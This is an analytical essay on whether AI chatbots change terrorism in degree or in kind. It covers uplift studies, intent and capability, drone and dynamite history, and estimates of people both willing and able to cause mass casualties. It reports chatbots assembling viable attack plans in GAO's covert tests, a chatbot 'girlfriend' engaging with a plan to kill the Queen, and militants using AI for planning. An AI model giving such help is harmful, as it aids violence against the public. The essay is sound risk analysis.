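# Does AI change terrorism in degree or in kind?

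## What AI uplift is, and four ways a threat can change in kind

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, explain procedures and draft plans. Some people have asked them for help with violence. Governments, AI companies and scholars of terrorism disagree about how much this matters. Some expect familiar kinds of terrorism to become somewhat more efficient. Others think AI changes who can carry out an attack, what attackers can do, or whether the police can stop them.

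In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested four widely used chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that the information its investigators obtained "wasn't new", but that the chatbots put it together into viable attack plans within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken. The change looks small if we consider only the information, since a patient person could already have found all of it, but very large if we consider the time saved. To assess it further, we need to specify what the chatbot's help is compared with and what sort of change would count as large.

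### Uplift depends on the comparison

The attackers in this debate are non-state actors, meaning people or groups who use violence without being part of a government. They range from a lone attacker with a knife to an insurgent army that holds territory. Diplomats use the term more broadly. Resolution 1540 is the Security Council's measure to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* applies the term to any individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which would include a smuggler or a trading company.

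Uplift is how much an AI model improves what someone can do, compared with whatever they would have used instead, usually the internet, books or other people. Researchers typically measure it with a randomised trial, in which one group attempts a task with AI and another attempts it without. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials, and point out that "uplift" is a slight misnomer, because in some trials the people with AI do no better.

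How much uplift the same AI help provides depends on the baseline. For example, a washing machine will not drain, and its owner, who has never repaired one, fixes it in two hours with a chatbot's guidance. With no help, the owner would probably have given up, so the chatbot turned a failure into a success. With a web search, the owner would have found a video of the same repair and finished by the evening, so the chatbot saved an afternoon. If the owner has a friend who repairs appliances for a living, the friend would have cleared the blocked filter in twenty minutes, so using the chatbot was slower.

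In the trials that Paskov and colleagues discuss, some researchers give the comparison group a basic internet search, while others give it access to human experts, and a figure for uplift means little unless the reader knows which. Uplift also depends on the user's skill. One interviewee, who works at an AI company, expected a person who had never used a chatbot to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use one.

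People also attempt different tasks once they have AI. METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026), from a research group that evaluates AI models, distinguishes the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it, the time it saves on the tasks they choose now that they have it, and the gain in the value of what they get done. These measures can differ widely. Suppose the owner of the washing machine goes on to rebuild a car's gearbox with AI. Without it, the job would have required months of study, so the time saved is enormous, but the gain in value may be no more than the modest fee a mechanic would have charged. GAO's comparison of hours with weeks measures only time saved, which could be worth a great deal to an attacker or almost nothing, depending on whether planning was the obstacle.

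### Intent and capability

Terrorism analysts divide a threat into intent, which is whether someone wants to attack, and capability, which is whether they can. *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a study by the American research organisation RAND of how to divide security grants among US cities, counts a person or group as a threat only when they have both. A skilled chemist who doesn't want to hurt anyone is not a threat, and neither is someone who wants to commit a massacre but has no means of doing so.

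Governments assess threats in much the same way. ProtectUK, the British police's counter-terrorism website, lists terrorists' capabilities and intentions among the factors that set the country's threat level, along with the available intelligence and the timescale. *Danger Zone*, a review of methods for assessing terrorism risk, reports that the Biden administration's main counter-terrorism memorandum also treated threat as intent plus capability.

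AI might affect either intent or capability. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user's violent fantasies could strengthen intent, which worries several analysts. But the argument over degree and kind is mostly about capability, meaning what AI lets people do if they already want to attack.

RAND's full account of risk also includes vulnerability, which is how likely an attack on a particular target is to succeed, and consequences, which are the damage if it does. A car bomb that would wreck a hotel may achieve little against a fortified base, even though the bomber's intent and capability are the same.

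### Degree and kind

A threat changes in degree when the same kinds of attacker carry out the same kinds of attack, but more often, more cheaply or with more success. Such a change can still be disastrous, as it would be if bombings in a country rose from ten a year to forty, all by the usual groups with the usual devices.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* breaks this down further for computer crime.

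This 2025 study takes as its baseline an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. It distinguishes between increases in the chance that an attack succeeds, the number of attacks, and the size and defences of the victims an attacker can reach. The first two are clearly changes in degree, but the third is harder to classify. A gang that moves from robbing corner shops to robbing supermarkets is still committing robbery, but if its victims keep getting bigger, at some point we would want a different word for what it does.

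A change in kind can mean any of four things, and older technologies supply examples of each.

*New acts* are things that no non-state actor could do before. For example, militant groups found in the 1960s that passenger jets let them seize a hundred hostages at once and fly them across a border.

*New actors* appear when an untrained individual can do something that used to require an organisation or an expert. Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, let one person carry an explosive charge that would earlier have required barrels of gunpowder and a group of conspirators.

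*New scale* means that the worst harm a non-state attack could plausibly cause rises many times over. Airliners are again the example. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes that attack as an unprecedented combination of two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism. So new scale does not require new methods. Even more harmful attacks may be possible. On a four-step scale of consequences that the US Defense Department uses, which *Danger Zone* reproduces, the 2000 bombing of the warship USS Cole is an example of the lowest step and 9/11 of the third. The top step, which no terrorist group has come near, is an existential threat, such as a very large attack with weapons of mass destruction.

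*Failed defences* means that the methods that used to stop most plots no longer do so. Encrypted messaging is a partial example. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Counterterrorism* lists it among the tools terrorists use to evade detection. Encryption deprived the police of some of what they used to learn by listening in, but they still had informants, physical surveillance and tips from worried relatives.

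In RAND's terms, new acts and new actors are changes in capability, new scale is a change in consequences, and failed defences make every target more vulnerable. Terrorism scholars also sort innovations another way. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke distinguish tactical innovation, which changes the method or place of an attack, from operational innovation, which changes a group's structure, propaganda or financing, and strategic innovation, which changes the group's goals or how it pursues them. These categories are useful for describing a group, but they don't measure how much an innovation matters, because the first hijacking and a slightly better way of hiding a knife are both tactical.

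### The same facts under different labels

Two analysts can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether it changes terrorism in kind, because they mean different things by "kind". CSIS expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" because it thinks AI will reinforce existing trends and is unlikely to create entirely new forms of terrorism. Yet CSIS also says that one of AI's greatest benefits to terrorists is that people with less training can do things only experts used to do. Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now runs strategy at a company that sells safety tools to AI developers, considers nearly the same change revolutionary. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026), he writes that raising the floor of capability is "as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling". They could both be right on this point,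 since CSIS is considering whether AI creates new kinds of terrorist acts, while Fishman is considering whether it allows new people to carry them out.

In Fishman's comparison with older weapons, nuclear weapons changed strategy through the scale of violence they allowed. Fishman also credits the AK-47 rifle with vast shifts because it made new tactics possible, even though it didn't allow violence on that scale. A definition of "revolutionary" that counts only new scale would therefore exclude the rifle.

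US congressman Pfluger (2026) warned in a letter that AI "could fundamentally alter the global terrorism landscape". His first example was the large volume of tailored propaganda that extremists can now produce at low cost. CSIS also expects propaganda to become cheaper and better tailored, but treats this as more of what was already happening.

Some of the disagreement is about timing. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people don't distinguish between how well users can do a task with AI now and how well they would do it after a few more years of practice. An analyst answering the first question can seem to contradict one answering the second.

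But some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. CSIS predicts a modest increase in the competence of lower-level attackers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, written in January 2026, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees a serious risk of a biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

GAO's finding is not evidence of new acts, since the information already existed. Whether it points to new actors depends on who would have done the weeks of work without a chatbot. The time saved is a difference in degree for a determined group that would have done the work anyway, but it could let someone who would otherwise have lost interest produce a plan. GAO's investigators are poor stand-ins for that person, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

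### When a difference in degree becomes one in kind

Gradual gains in capability can produce a sudden change in outcomes when something else has a fixed limit. Similarly, heating water from 20°C to 90°C only makes it hotter, but another ten degrees makes it boil at sea level. People's patience is a good candidate for such a limit. Suppose a thousand people want to do something difficult, but none will spend more than a weekend on it. A tool that cuts the work from twelve weeks to six doubles their speed, but the work still takes too long for any of them. The same is true when the next tool cuts it to three weeks. After a few more halvings, the work fits into two days and all thousand can do it, although the last improvement was proportionally no larger than the first.

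Real people's patience varies, so the numbers would rise over a range instead of jumping at one point. How steeply they rose would depend on how many people were just beyond the old limit, which nobody has measured for would-be mass killers. Amodei considers the possibility that a process lasting months would demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have, even with an AI guiding them, and calls this "very flimsy protection". Even that protection would weaken if the process took days instead of months.

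Gradual change like this is easy to miss. One interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called it a "boiling frog" problem because the baseline keeps moving as developers add AI to everyday tools and freely available models improve. A researcher who compares each new model with the one before it may find a small gain each time and never add up the gains. The same models might look like a radical change when compared with what people could do in 2021, before chatbots were common.

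### Three views

CSIS argues that AI will make existing kinds of terrorism more efficient, but that much of what makes violence difficult will remain, such as the need for composure, trust and practical experience. Amodei argues that mass killing has been rare partly because people with the skill to do it seldom want to, and that AI could give that skill to people who do. Fishman argues that AI, together with drones and better sensors, will let ever-smaller groups carry out targeted violence from a distance, accurately enough for terrorists but not for most military purposes.

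## The view that AI makes existing terrorism more efficient

The most detailed argument for a change in degree is *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026), by Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, three security scholars at Coventry University in England. They argue that generative AI, which produces text, images or video, makes some terrorist activities cheaper and quicker, but that there is little evidence so far that it lets terrorists do anything they could not do before. CSIS takes a similar view and offers an explanation of why terrorist groups are slow to change their methods.

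### What a tool offers its user

Glazzard and colleagues start from the theory of affordances, which the psychologist James J. Gibson developed to describe what an environment offers the creatures in it. An affordance depends on the user as well as the thing. For example, a tree offers a squirrel food and an escape from a dog, but it offers the dog very little.

A tool's features are what its designers built into it, while its affordances are what a particular person can do with it, including things the designers may never have imagined. In the 1970s, a Swiss company sold a small timer that reminded drivers when their parking was about to expire. The Provisional IRA, an Irish republican group, discovered that it was a cheap and reliable timer for bombs. Theorists call a use that is hard to foresee a hidden affordance. A false affordance is something a tool seems to offer but doesn't. For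 example, a chatbot that confidently gives wrong instructions has a false affordance for anyone who trusts it.

A list of what chatbots can do is therefore a poor guide to what terrorists will get from them. Glazzard and colleagues instead took two existing lists of what makes a tool attractive to violent people, with 19 properties between them, and reduced them to three tests:

- *Capability* is what the tool can do for a terrorist.
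- *Availability* is how easily a terrorist can get it and use it.
- *Effect* is what it achieves, both physically and in the minds of the people whom terrorists want to frighten or win over.

They acknowledge that nobody has validated either list empirically, so the tests help organise the evidence but don't prove anything by themselves.

Generative AI easily passes the test of availability, since the tools are free or cheap, simple to use and often hard for the police to notice. Access is more limited in Chad and Mozambique, which both face severe terrorist threats. Only 13 percent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 percent in Mozambique used the internet in 2025. But the main doubts are about capability and effect, and they differ from one activity to another.

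### Propaganda, recruitment, planning and weapons

The gain in capability is clearest in propaganda, because terrorists can now produce more of it, faster and for less money. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that the effect will be nearly as large. People ignore messages, misunderstand them and argue with them, which is why communication scholars have largely given up the theory that a media message works like an injection on whoever receives it. Everyone else, including governments that want to discourage terrorism, can also produce more material. If a recruiter goes from posting ten videos a week to a thousand while everything else on the platform also grows a hundredfold, the recruiter's share of what people see stays the same.

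Followers of religious groups may also not accept a machine as an authority. Broekaert and Clarke describe how an Islamic State supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about the group's March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, and other supporters argued over whether their religion allowed it. Later videos blurred the artificial newsreader's face, apparently to respect a prohibition on making images of living beings. In June 2025, the magazine of the group's Afghan branch called AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then withdrew the claim but kept its practical advice on AI. So the objections changed how supporters used AI but didn't stop them from using it.

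On recruitment, the best-known case is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. Glazzard and colleagues accept that technology can help someone move towards violence, but think it is rarely the cause. They found no research showing how anyone could automate such a complicated and social process. CSIS is more worried, and thinks that chatbots acting as companions and mentors may turn out to be AI's most socially significant effect on terrorism. Both expect a change in degree, but they disagree about where most of it will occur.

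AI can also help terrorists with research and reconnaissance. Investigative journalists already use language models to work through huge document leaks, and someone planning an attack could study a target in the same way. But terrorists could already do this from a laptop, using maps, photographs and official websites, so Glazzard and colleagues consider the change a gain in efficiency. The research behind this judgement is thin. They cite a review of 28 studies of AI and terrorism, only one of which discussed the value of better access to information, and only in passing. GAO's covert test of chatbots, published six months after their article, fits their view, because the information was old and the chatbots saved time.

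Proponents of this view find many scenarios in which AI leads to new weapons, but little evidence that a chatbot's answers could give terrorists a method nobody had thought of. Inventive terrorists tend to find new uses for ordinary objects and seldom rely on advanced science. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons still require considerable skill, including tacit knowledge that people acquire only through practice. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never demonstrated a serious ability to use them.

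### Why groups keep to guns and bombs

CSIS bases its forecast on how terrorist organisations make decisions. Over the last decade, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks. A group considering a new weapon has to compare it with these, which already bring fear, news coverage and political division at low cost. The new weapon might do a little better, but if it fails, the group has wasted scarce money and embarrassed itself, and the police may be able to trace the people who made it. Mistakes can also alienate supporters or lead a government to destroy the group's safe haven. Practising first would reduce the risk of failure but give informers and surveillance more chances to discover the plan. Terrorist groups also have few members who are scientists or engineers.

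Groups do change. In 2023, Pakistan-based Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. CSIS treats this as typical because the group found a use for a technology that others had developed.

CSIS expects AI to make terrorists only modestly more competent because it doubts that many of the attacks that now fail would succeed with better information. Untrained attackers panic, neglect secrecy or get the logistics wrong, and AI can't supply the money, experience and trusted accomplices that a sophisticated operation requires.

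One good reply to this is that groups have been cautious because trying new methods was slow and risky, and AI makes some of that experimentation quicker and safer. Asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar method takes an evening and requires no accomplice who might talk to the police. Broekaert and Clarke draw on the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who argued that terrorists face a trade-off between staying hidden and getting things done. Time spent on secrecy can't be spent on planning, and the police can intercept messages between members. A private chatbot could ease both problems.

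AI reduces the effort of planning an attack much more than it reduces the consequences of failure. A bomb that doesn't explode exposes the people who planted it, even if AI helped them plan the attack. Easier planning will therefore probably lead first to more plots with familiar weapons, as CSIS predicts, and only later, if at all, to plots with unfamiliar ones.

The other reply is that more efficient use of familiar weapons could kill a great many people. An opinion article, Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), compares pairs of attacks of roughly the same type:

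| Less deadly attack | Killed | Deadlier attack | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | 5 | Oklahoma City bombing | 168 |
| San Bernardino shooting | 14 | Paris attacks by the Islamic State | 130 |

The article attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, and argues that AI can help with all three. CSIS and Breaking Defense both cite incompetence and poor logistics as major reasons attacks fail. CSIS concludes that AI will help only a little, while Breaking Defense concludes that better information can overcome these obstacles.

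The comparison doesn't settle which is right. The Oklahoma City bombers had learned from military training as well as manuals, and the Paris attackers had an organisation behind them, so some of the difference is due to things that CSIS says AI can't supply. Still, moving from the Boston figure to the Oklahoma City figure would be a large change in degree, multiplying the deaths more than thirty times without any new type of weapon or any attack worse than those we have already seen.

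The 80 percent figure is also less reassuring than it looks because it counts attacks, not deaths. The September 11 hijackers carried out the deadliest terrorist attack in history without guns or bombs.

### Past alarms

Glazzard and colleagues point out that leaders have warned of new kinds of terrorism before. In March 2003, on the eve of the invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, told Parliament that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction together threatened "our way of life". The fear that a group like al-Qaeda would obtain such weapons was a major part of the case for war. In 2009, President Obama warned that terror could come from "a few key strokes on the computer". Seventeen years later, Glazzard and colleagues write, no one can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

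Meanwhile, attackers stabbed people, drove vehicles into crowds and broadcast killings live on social media. The researchers who had studied livestreaming made better forecasts than those who had warned of cyberweapons. Glazzard and colleagues see a pattern going back to the nineteenth century, in which terrorists quickly adopt new means of communication, such as newspapers, television and social media, because terrorism is itself a way of sending a message. They mostly carry out the violence with whatever is cheap and easy to get.

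People whose job is to look for threats may also tend to overestimate them. Jonathan Evans, then the head of Britain's domestic security agency, joked in 2012 that "when intelligence folk smell roses they look for the funeral", and added that predictions of ever more alarming threats had rarely come true. Glazzard and colleagues think such predictions do harm because they take money and attention from more likely dangers.

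These examples are weaker evidence about AI than they appear. The warning about Iraq depended on stockpiles that the country didn't have. That is a good reason to distrust politicians' claims about secret arsenals, but it is little evidence of what terrorists do with a technology they can get. Cyberterrorism is a closer comparison, because computers were already widespread in 2009. But perhaps terrorists didn't carry out destructive cyberattacks because few had the skills, which AI might provide. In that case, the absence of such attacks so far would be a poor guide to the next ten years.

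### Dynamite, rifles and drones

One of the two lists that Glazzard and colleagues used comes from *Power to the People*, international security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's history of how weapons reach non-state actors. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, Hammes's (2020) review of the book, gives Cronin's list of what terrorists and insurgents look for in a technology. They want it to be accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and conceal. It also helps if it suits many situations, works well with other new technologies, makes a powerful symbol and can be used in unexpected ways.

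In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions, in which governments and scientific elites control access to an invention, from open ones, in which anyone can buy it and experiment with it. Nuclear weapons and radar belonged to a closed revolution, while drones and smartphones belong to an open one. This distinction seems to support the case for a change in degree, since it explains why terrorists have preferred rifles to nuclear weapons. But Cronin takes it as a warning, and thinks the best precedent for drones and smartphones is the late nineteenth century, when dynamite spread around the world. On this view, the two decades after 9/11 are too short and unusual a period to show what terrorists will do next.

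Alfred Nobel invented dynamite for mining and construction. Armies found it unsuitable for artillery, so terrorists learned to make small bombs with it before governments had thought much about the possibility. Nobel's patents didn't stop dynamite from spreading. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a symposium on Cronin's book, one reviewer reports the book's finding that as many as 125 varieties appeared. Cronin also collected reports of 1,291 bombings, and Hammes notes that the great majority took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. Attacks spread as the supply did, and in Europe regulation later helped to reduce them.

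The AK-47 rifle began as a closed technology, which the Soviet Union kept secret for years before exporting it to allies and letting them manufacture it. According to figures Cronin cites, rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. Cronin calls the rifle only one reason for the rise, and there were many others, including the retreat of the European empires.

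Commercial drones are a more recent example, and terrorism experts did not foresee their use. Broekaert and Clarke quote the analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits he dismissed the early warnings. Like many others, he had imagined terrorists trying to copy large American military drones, which the US air force would have shot down. Instead, the Islamic State adapted small drones sold in shops. In October 2016, two Kurdish fighters died when an Islamic State drone they had shot down exploded. The following year, according to Hammes, the group flew 70 drone missions in 24 hours and almost stopped the Iraqi security forces from moving.

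Other groups soon followed. ACLED (2025), an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in attacks within five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Adoption can be very quick once it starts. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that ACLED recorded one drone attack in the country in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. By then, almost all of Colombia's major armed groups were thought to have drones.

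Dynamite and drones were both cheap, commercial and easy to adapt, which fits what Glazzard and colleagues say about the technologies terrorists choose. But their history undermines the inference that such technologies only make terrorism more efficient. Dynamite created new actors, and drones made a new act possible by letting the Islamic State view the battlefield from the air, an ability until then largely limited to states. These were changes in kind, although neither technology has produced an attack as deadly as 9/11.

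AI chatbots have most of the properties on Cronin's list. They are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to conceal and useful for almost anything. Their effectiveness is in doubt, and most of Glazzard and colleagues' doubts are also about effectiveness. *Power to the People* doesn't resolve this. According to another reviewer in the Law and colleagues symposium, Cronin, writing before ChatGPT existed, thought non-state actors were unlikely to obtain full artificial intelligence and would make do with partly autonomous systems.

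Terrorists' use of drones also offers some support for CSIS's emphasis on organisation. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, describes how the Islamic State set up a specialised drone unit, recruited engineers and bought parts through front companies, and how holding territory gave it somewhere to experiment. In late 2024, the group sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its branch around Lake Chad. The drones were easy to buy, but the group still needed people to teach others how to use them. It is unclear how much of that teaching a chatbot could replace.

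### How much an empty record proves

Glazzard and colleagues rely heavily on the lack of demonstrated use. Their critics can answer that new weapons often look useless at first. Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, divide terrorists' adoption of a new technology into four phases. Early attempts go badly. Attackers then improve as the commercial product does, though they still suffer setbacks. In the third phase, they achieve a breakthrough and their success rate rises sharply. Finally, governments and companies develop countermeasures, and each side adapts to the other.

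For drones, this took more than twenty years. In 1994, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to turn a remote-controlled helicopter into a weapon, but it crashed. An analyst reviewing the record three and a half years later would have found almost nothing, and might have concluded that terrorists had no use for drones. Glazzard and colleagues published their article three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, which may also be too early to judge how useful AI will be to terrorists.

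But Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues based their account on social media and drones, both of which terrorists did learn to use. A technology that never catches on would look much the same in its early years, so early failures don't show whether terrorists will eventually adopt a technology. Since at least 2015, analysts have discussed the possibility of terrorists using self-driving cars to deliver explosives, but as Broekaert and Clarke note, it hasn't happened.

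The record is also incomplete. Broekaert and Clarke, who largely agree that AI has so far extended older practices, warn that many foiled plots never become public, so the small number of known cases partly reflects the limits of what researchers can see. The known cases include one reported by Breaking Defense, which cites a study that found members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian insurgent group, using AI to plan attacks.

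The idea that terrorists are late adopters needs qualification too. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, published a warning that treating this as universal creates a dangerous blind spot. Its example is the American white supremacist Louis Beam, whose followers were using computers in 1984, when fewer than one American in ten owned one. They used them to communicate, which fits the pattern Glazzard and colleagues describe, but groups also differ in how they adopt technology. In Asia Times, the terrorism scholar Sara Harmouch calls the CSIS argument convincing, and says al-Qaeda's networks approach AI more slowly and deliberately than the Islamic State's, whose supporters experiment first and work out the doctrine afterwards. A forecast based on the typical group could therefore miss an early adopter.

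### Attackers with no supporters to lose

Much of the evidence that terrorists are cautious concerns organisations with political aims. CSIS argues that most of them have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, which are hard to carry out, hard to control and likely to harm the people they claim to represent. Even the Islamic State wouldn't want a disease to spread among its own supporters.

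This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and represents nobody. CSIS acknowledges this and calls nihilistic individuals and cults the bigger danger. The FBI now uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who act mainly out of hatred of society and a desire to see it collapse. They have no supporters to alienate and no safe haven to protect, and those who also expect to die in the attack have little to fear from arrest. Such people therefore face few of the risks that make a group conservative, but they also lack a group's money, helpers and experience.

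For this reason, CSIS combines its modest forecast with a call for "sustained vigilance" on biology. It expects skill, equipment and materials to remain serious obstacles, but concedes that even a small improvement could be dangerous in the hands of a determined attacker. It wants governments to support rigorous testing of what AI models can do with chemistry and biology. Suppose, for example, that the chance of an attack that kills a million people is one in a thousand each year, an average of a thousand deaths a year. If AI raised the chance to two in a thousand, the attack would remain very unlikely, but the average would rise to two thousand deaths a year.

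Glazzard and colleagues agree that any risk is worth examining and that a terrorist bioweapon is an alarming prospect. They would still prioritise other misuses of AI, such as cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals, which they consider potentially far more likely and more damaging than AI-enabled terrorism.

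## The view that AI puts mass killing within reach of individuals

CSIS expects that most people who want to kill at random will continue to lack the skill, but Amodei thinks AI could supply it. He takes this worry from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote about 25 years ago that genetics and other new technologies would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", because using them would not require large facilities or rare materials. If Amodei is right, AI would bring both new actors and new scale.

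### Ability and motive

The argument goes like this:

1. Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers indiscriminately.
2. Very few people could do it with a disease, because that takes years of training.
3. People with the training usually have careers and a good deal to lose, so they are even less likely than others to want to.
4. Ability and motive have therefore hardly ever met in one person, and this has protected everyone else.
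5. An AI that supplied the ability to anyone who asked would remove the protection, even if nobody became more violent.

Amodei contrasts a disturbed loner, who can carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague, with a molecular biologist, who could release one but has a stable life and a promising career. He fears that AI will give the loner the biologist's ability without the biologist's reasons for restraint. He worries less about a chatbot revealing any single fact than about it guiding someone through a long process over weeks or months, much as a support line helps a customer who doesn't understand computers.

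Amodei names three exceptions: Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years while sending bombs through the post; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001; and Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious disease, and Amodei's explanation is that doing so was beyond even their abilities. That is a good explanation for Aum, which wanted Ebola and failed to get it. But Kaczynski picked individual victims, and the anthrax letters went to particular newsrooms and senators. Kaczynski and Ivins may have lacked the motive for mass killing as well as the means, in which case willing experts are even rarer than Amodei's list suggests.

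Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the claim that ability and motive rarely go together. Amodei replies that difficult attacks select for able people, so those who succeed will be skilled however rare the motive is among skilled people. This reply only works for attacks that require skill. It wouldn't explain an excess of educated people among those who attack with knives or cars, since almost anyone can do that.

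### Easy nukes

The philosophical version of the argument comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. The paper starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

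Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish related work, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. Before long, any inventive science student could have worked it out. A government could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but foreign scientists would have made the same discovery and fragments of glass would have remained everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities, and he concludes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

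Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently from now. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. At present, no state can reliably stop every individual from doing something highly illegal, no world authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary enormously. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The threat of punishment doesn't deter them, so Bostrom sees extremely intensive surveillance as the only general protection against easy mass destruction.

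Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. One of his examples is a set of biological tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions. Such a situation might arise without a new weapon if, as Amodei argues, AI reduces the training needed to use dangerous technology that already exists.

### Counting the willing and able

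Esvelt, in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, estimates that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch. Kevin Esvelt is a biologist at MIT who studies how to advance biotechnology safely. Bostrom, for his part, finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose the share is exactly one in a million, and that 30,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe. The expected number who are both willing and able is:

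30,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.03

In other words, there is about a 3 percent chance that even one such person exists. Now suppose that AI makes 30 million people able:

30,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 30

AI hasn't changed the number of people willing to commit mass killing, which is still about 8,000 in a population of eight billion. Almost none of them had the skill before, but now probably about thirty do, so it is almost certain that at least one person is both willing and able.

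This calculation assumes that willingness is independent of ability, so that a virologist is as likely as anyone else to want to commit a massacre. Amodei thinks virologists are less likely to want this. They could also be more likely to, if people who want to kill on a huge scale train in virology for that purpose. People willing to commit a massacre might also be unusually bad at completing any project. The table uses invented figures to show how much each possibility matters.

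| Assumption | Willing and able before | Willing and able after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness is independent of ability | 0.03 | 30 | 1,000 times |
| Experts are ten times less willing than others | 0.003 | About 30 | About 10,000 times |
| Experts are ten times more willing than others | 0.3 | About 30 | About 100 times |
| Only one in a hundred of the newly able and willing would see it through | 0.03 | About 0.3 | About 10 times |

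The experts' restraint affects only the starting point. It explains why we have been safe so far and makes the change look more dramatic, but the final number depends almost entirely on the people who gain the ability through AI. If they lack the patience for months of careful work, most of the danger disappears, even if 30 million people are capable in theory. The most important assumption is therefore about the character of people who have never had the chance to carry out such an attack.

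*Willing* is also vague about time, since someone who would cause a catastrophe under some circumstances may never do so. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) therefore gives each able person a yearly chance *p* of ending civilisation. If there are *n* such people, the median time until one does is about 0.69 / (*n* × *p*) years. For 180,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each, it is 3.8 years. If the attack instead cost a billion dollars, only the 2,755 people and families who had that much could pay for it, and the median would be 251 years.

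In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) built a similar model with publication records from PubMed, a database of medical research, and got a median survival time of decades to centuries. Sotos offers this as a reason why we haven't heard from other civilisations.

These figures show how quickly the danger would grow as more people became able to carry out such an attack, but they are poor forecasts. The figure of 3.8 years is based on the assumptions that a civilisation-ending plague is possible and that anyone with sophisticated knowledge of genetics could make one. Both are much stronger than Amodei needs for his argument.

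### Wider access and greater maximum harm

AI can make biology more dangerous by letting more people do what experts can already do, or by enabling something worse than any expert could do before. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) attributes these effects to different kinds of AI. Language models mainly widen access. They can explain scientific work to beginners, help them when an experiment goes wrong, and point out things they didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink gives the example of Aum's chief virologist, who may have misunderstood something basic about his material that a chatbot could have explained.

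Biological design tools mainly raise the maximum harm an attack could cause. Researchers train these programs on biological data, such as protein sequences, to help design new proteins and perhaps one day whole organisms. Some biologists think that natural diseases face a trade-off between spreading easily and being deadly. Sandbrink fears that design tools could eventually overcome this trade-off and produce a pathogen worse than would arise naturally. When Sandbrink wrote, using the tools well still required a skilled group.

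Language models increase the number of people able to start an epidemic, while design tools increase the number of deaths each of them could cause. Either could be a change in kind without the other. There would be new actors if a thousand times as many people could start a moderate epidemic, and a new scale of harm if a handful of experts could start an unprecedented one. The worst case combines the two. Sandbrink expected this combination in 2023, because language models could learn to operate the design tools for users or become better designers themselves.

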